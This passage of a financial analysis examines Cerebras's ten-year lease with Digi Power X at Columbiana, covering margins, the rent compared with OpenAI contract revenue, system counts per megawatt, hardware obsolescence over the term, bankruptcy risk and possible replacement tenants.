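Cerebras's main problem when it signed was a lack of buildings. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said in June that "buildings are the limiting factor" (Dina, 2026, *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*). The company warned at the time that its core gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, would fall from 46.5% to between 36% and 38% in the second quarter. Dina attributed the expected fall to the shortage of space.

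The squeeze on margins seems to have been milder than Cerebras feared. In June it expected a core gross margin of 38% to 41% for the full year, and in August Cerebras (2026) raised that forecast to 41% to 43%. But it also planned to increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026, so it would soon need space for many more machines.

Digi Power X offered space within eight months, on a site that already had a substation. Large landlords often have waiting lists, and they can choose tenants with better credit or ask for a guarantee like the ones Cipher and Hut 8 got from Google. Cerebras was not yet listed in early May, and a small landlord that badly needed its first big tenant was more likely to accept it than a large one.

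The OpenAI contract suggests how much opening sooner is worth to Cerebras. OpenAI agreed to pay more than $20 billion for 750 MW, or about $27 million per megawatt. If OpenAI uses each megawatt for three years, Cerebras would earn about $8.9 million per megawatt a year, more than three times the Columbiana rent. At that rate, Phase 1's 15 MW would bring in about $11 million a month, against $3.4 million in rent.

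Columbiana costs about $5.2 million more per megawatt over ten years than WhiteFiber's similar lease. At the OpenAI rate, Cerebras would earn that much revenue per megawatt in seven months. Paying the extra would make sense if Columbiana opened at least seven months before the next best site, though Cerebras's other costs might raise that to a year or more. If part of the difference covers electricity, Cerebras is paying a smaller premium for speed, which is easier to justify.

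Cerebras also took little risk in choosing an untested builder. It appears to owe rent only when a phase is ready, and even if the Columbiana project failed completely, it would lose only 7% of its contracted capacity. It might have computers in storage and a customer waiting, which would be expensive for a few months but would not threaten the company. Cerebras presumably inspected the site, so its decision to sign is some evidence that Digi Power X can deliver, but the evidence would be stronger if Cerebras had more to lose.

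### How many systems 40 MW could run

Each CS-3 draws about 23 kW at peak, so 40 MW could power at most about 1,740 of them. The actual number depends on how much of the power goes to other equipment.

| Share of the 40 MW that goes to CS-3s | Number of CS-3s |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 1,740 |
| 85% | 1,480 |
| 70% | 1,220 |
| 50% | 870 |

These figures assume that every system runs at its peak at once. Cerebras could install somewhat more systems if it slowed some of them when power demand was highest. For a site that runs only Cerebras equipment, about 1,500 systems is a reasonable guess.

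The lower rows have become more relevant since December 1, when NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would combine its systems with Cerebras's. The two companies divide inference into two steps. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a cabinet containing 72 GPUs, reads the user's prompt, which requires a lot of calculation that GPUs can do in parallel. The CS-3 then writes the answer, the step that depends most on memory speed. Cerebras software moves the intermediate results from one machine to the other, according to *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job* (Peddie, 2026).

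If the Cerebras and Nvidia machines had to be close together, Cerebras might want Nvidia cabinets in its Columbiana space. Each cabinet draws roughly 140 kW, so half the power would run about 140 of them and the other half about 870 CS-3s. The even split is a guess, because the companies gave no power figures for the combined design, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). Digi Power X would collect the same rent either way, but it might have to cool much denser equipment than it had planned for.

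### Ten years of rent and shorter-lived chips

Cerebras has promised to rent the space for ten years, which is probably longer than any computer it installs there will remain competitive. AI companies commonly expect to use their hardware for three to six years. The CS-3 will probably age quickly, since the roadmap Cerebras announced with Nvidia introduces two successors, the CS-4 and CS-5, in 2027. The machines installed in Phase 1 this winter may be two generations old before the site's first anniversary, or soon after.

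An older machine can still earn money, though customers may run smaller models on it or pay less. But the rent does not fall as the machine ages, so at some point Cerebras would do better to replace it with one that does more work per megawatt. If Cerebras replaced all its machines every five years, two sets would fit the ten-year term almost exactly. If it replaced them every four years, the third set would arrive in about 2035, with only two years of the term left. Cerebras would then have to decide whether to renew the agreement before buying that set, or keep the old machines running until the term ended.

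At the OpenAI contract's rate of $27 million per megawatt, Columbiana's 40 MW would bring in about $1.07 billion, the same as the ten-year rent, leaving nothing for the chips. Revenue from one set of computers would not cover both, so Cerebras has to sell the same megawatts again after the first contract ends.

The rent's share of revenue in the meantime depends on how long OpenAI uses each megawatt for its money:

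| Years of use | Revenue per MW per year | Columbiana rent as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $8.9 million | 30% |
| 4 | $6.7 million | 40% |
| 5 | $5.3 million | 50% |

In its first-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) reported a core gross margin of 53% on cloud and other services, so the direct costs of those services, including data center space, were 47% of revenue. At five years of use, the Columbiana rent alone would exceed that. At four years, it would leave only 7% of revenue for the computers and other direct costs. Cerebras must expect a shorter period of use, higher prices from other customers, or help from OpenAI in paying for the buildings. The last is plausible because Cerebras already has some revenue from passing costs on to customers. If OpenAI pays for data center space on top of the $20 billion, the rent is a much lighter burden, at least while OpenAI remains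 a customer.

The strongest reason to think the space will keep its value is that new chips will still need electricity and cooling. If a successor to the CS-3 drew twice as much power, Columbiana would hold half as many machines, but the total load would still be 40 MW, with the same amount of heat to remove. A grid connection also lasts for decades. If power remains scarce, Cerebras would be foolish to give up a working site just because the computers there were out of date.

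A data center's pipes, cables and floors have to suit the size and weight of each machine, the temperature of the water it needs and the power each cabinet draws. Data centers from the 2010s still have power and buildings, but many cannot house modern AI hardware without major work. Digi Power X could face a similar problem in the early 2030s. Assuming $2 million per megawatt, refitting the Cerebras space would cost $80 million, about nine months' rent. The effect on Digi Power X would depend on whether it or Cerebras had to pay.

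Wafer-sized chips could also lose out to some other design. The partnership with Nvidia makes this less likely in the next few years, because it lets companies that already own GPUs add Cerebras machines instead of choosing between the two. But the partnership also makes Cerebras dependent on its largest competitor. If a future Nvidia system could generate answers as quickly as a wafer-sized chip, Nvidia would have little reason to keep sharing the work with Cerebras.

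Cerebras's own data centers could also make renewal less likely. By the mid-2030s it may have large sites where it pays only for upkeep and electricity, and it would probably fill those before renewing expensive rented space.

### Who else could use the space

Because the contract is take-or-pay, Cerebras would have good reason to find someone to take over any space it no longer needed. Digi Power X would be hurt more if Cerebras went bankrupt. US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company abandon a lease, and it generally caps the landlord's claim for future rent at one to three years' rent. With five years left at Columbiana, the cap would be one year's rent, or about $107 million of the $535 million outstanding, and Digi Power X might recover only part of that. The cap might not apply if a court treated the agreement as a license.

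The data center might stay in use even if Cerebras went bankrupt. If OpenAI or another large customer relied on the machines there, it might take over the agreement or help a buyer do so, because the computers would already be installed and working, and moving them would take months.

If Cerebras stopped needing or paying for the space, the most likely replacements would be AI cloud companies like those that rent from WhiteFiber and Cipher. Nvidia's recent systems also use liquid cooling, so these companies could use the building's water loop. About 285 Nvidia GB300 cabinets could run on 40 MW, although each uses far more power for its size than Cerebras's machines do. The largest technology companies usually want bigger sites, and Digi Power X could hardly afford to fill the space with its own GPUs.

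Interest in such sites is currently high. In June, *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* (Amir, 2026) reported that the developer AiOnX was paying $500 million for a major stake in Genesis Digital Assets, a bitcoin miner, and planned to turn its mining sites into AI data centers. Those sites still needed conversion, so a finished, liquid-cooled building should be worth more per megawatt. In early December, Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) described new agreements involving Hut 8, Blackstone and AWS, among others, but stressed that access to power and committed customers make some megawatts much more valuable than others. Without Cerebras, the Columbiana site would still have power but would lack a customer.

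Today's market is a poor guide to how easily Digi Power X could replace Cerebras if it failed. The most likely cause of failure is a general fall in demand for AI computing, which would also hurt the other possible tenants. When the news about OpenAI's revenue came out in December, shares in the AI cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius fell more than 11%, according to CFi.CN.

If Cerebras left with five years remaining, the space stood empty for a year, and a new tenant then paid $1.79 million per megawatt a year plus its own electricity, Digi Power X would collect about $286 million over the five years instead of $535 million, before any compensation from Cerebras. The new rent of $72 million a year would cover the $16 million of running costs and $33 million of loan payments assumed earlier. During the empty year, however, the project company would owe the loan payments with no rent coming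 in. If it had no reserve, Digi Power X would have to put in more money or risk losing the campus to the lender.
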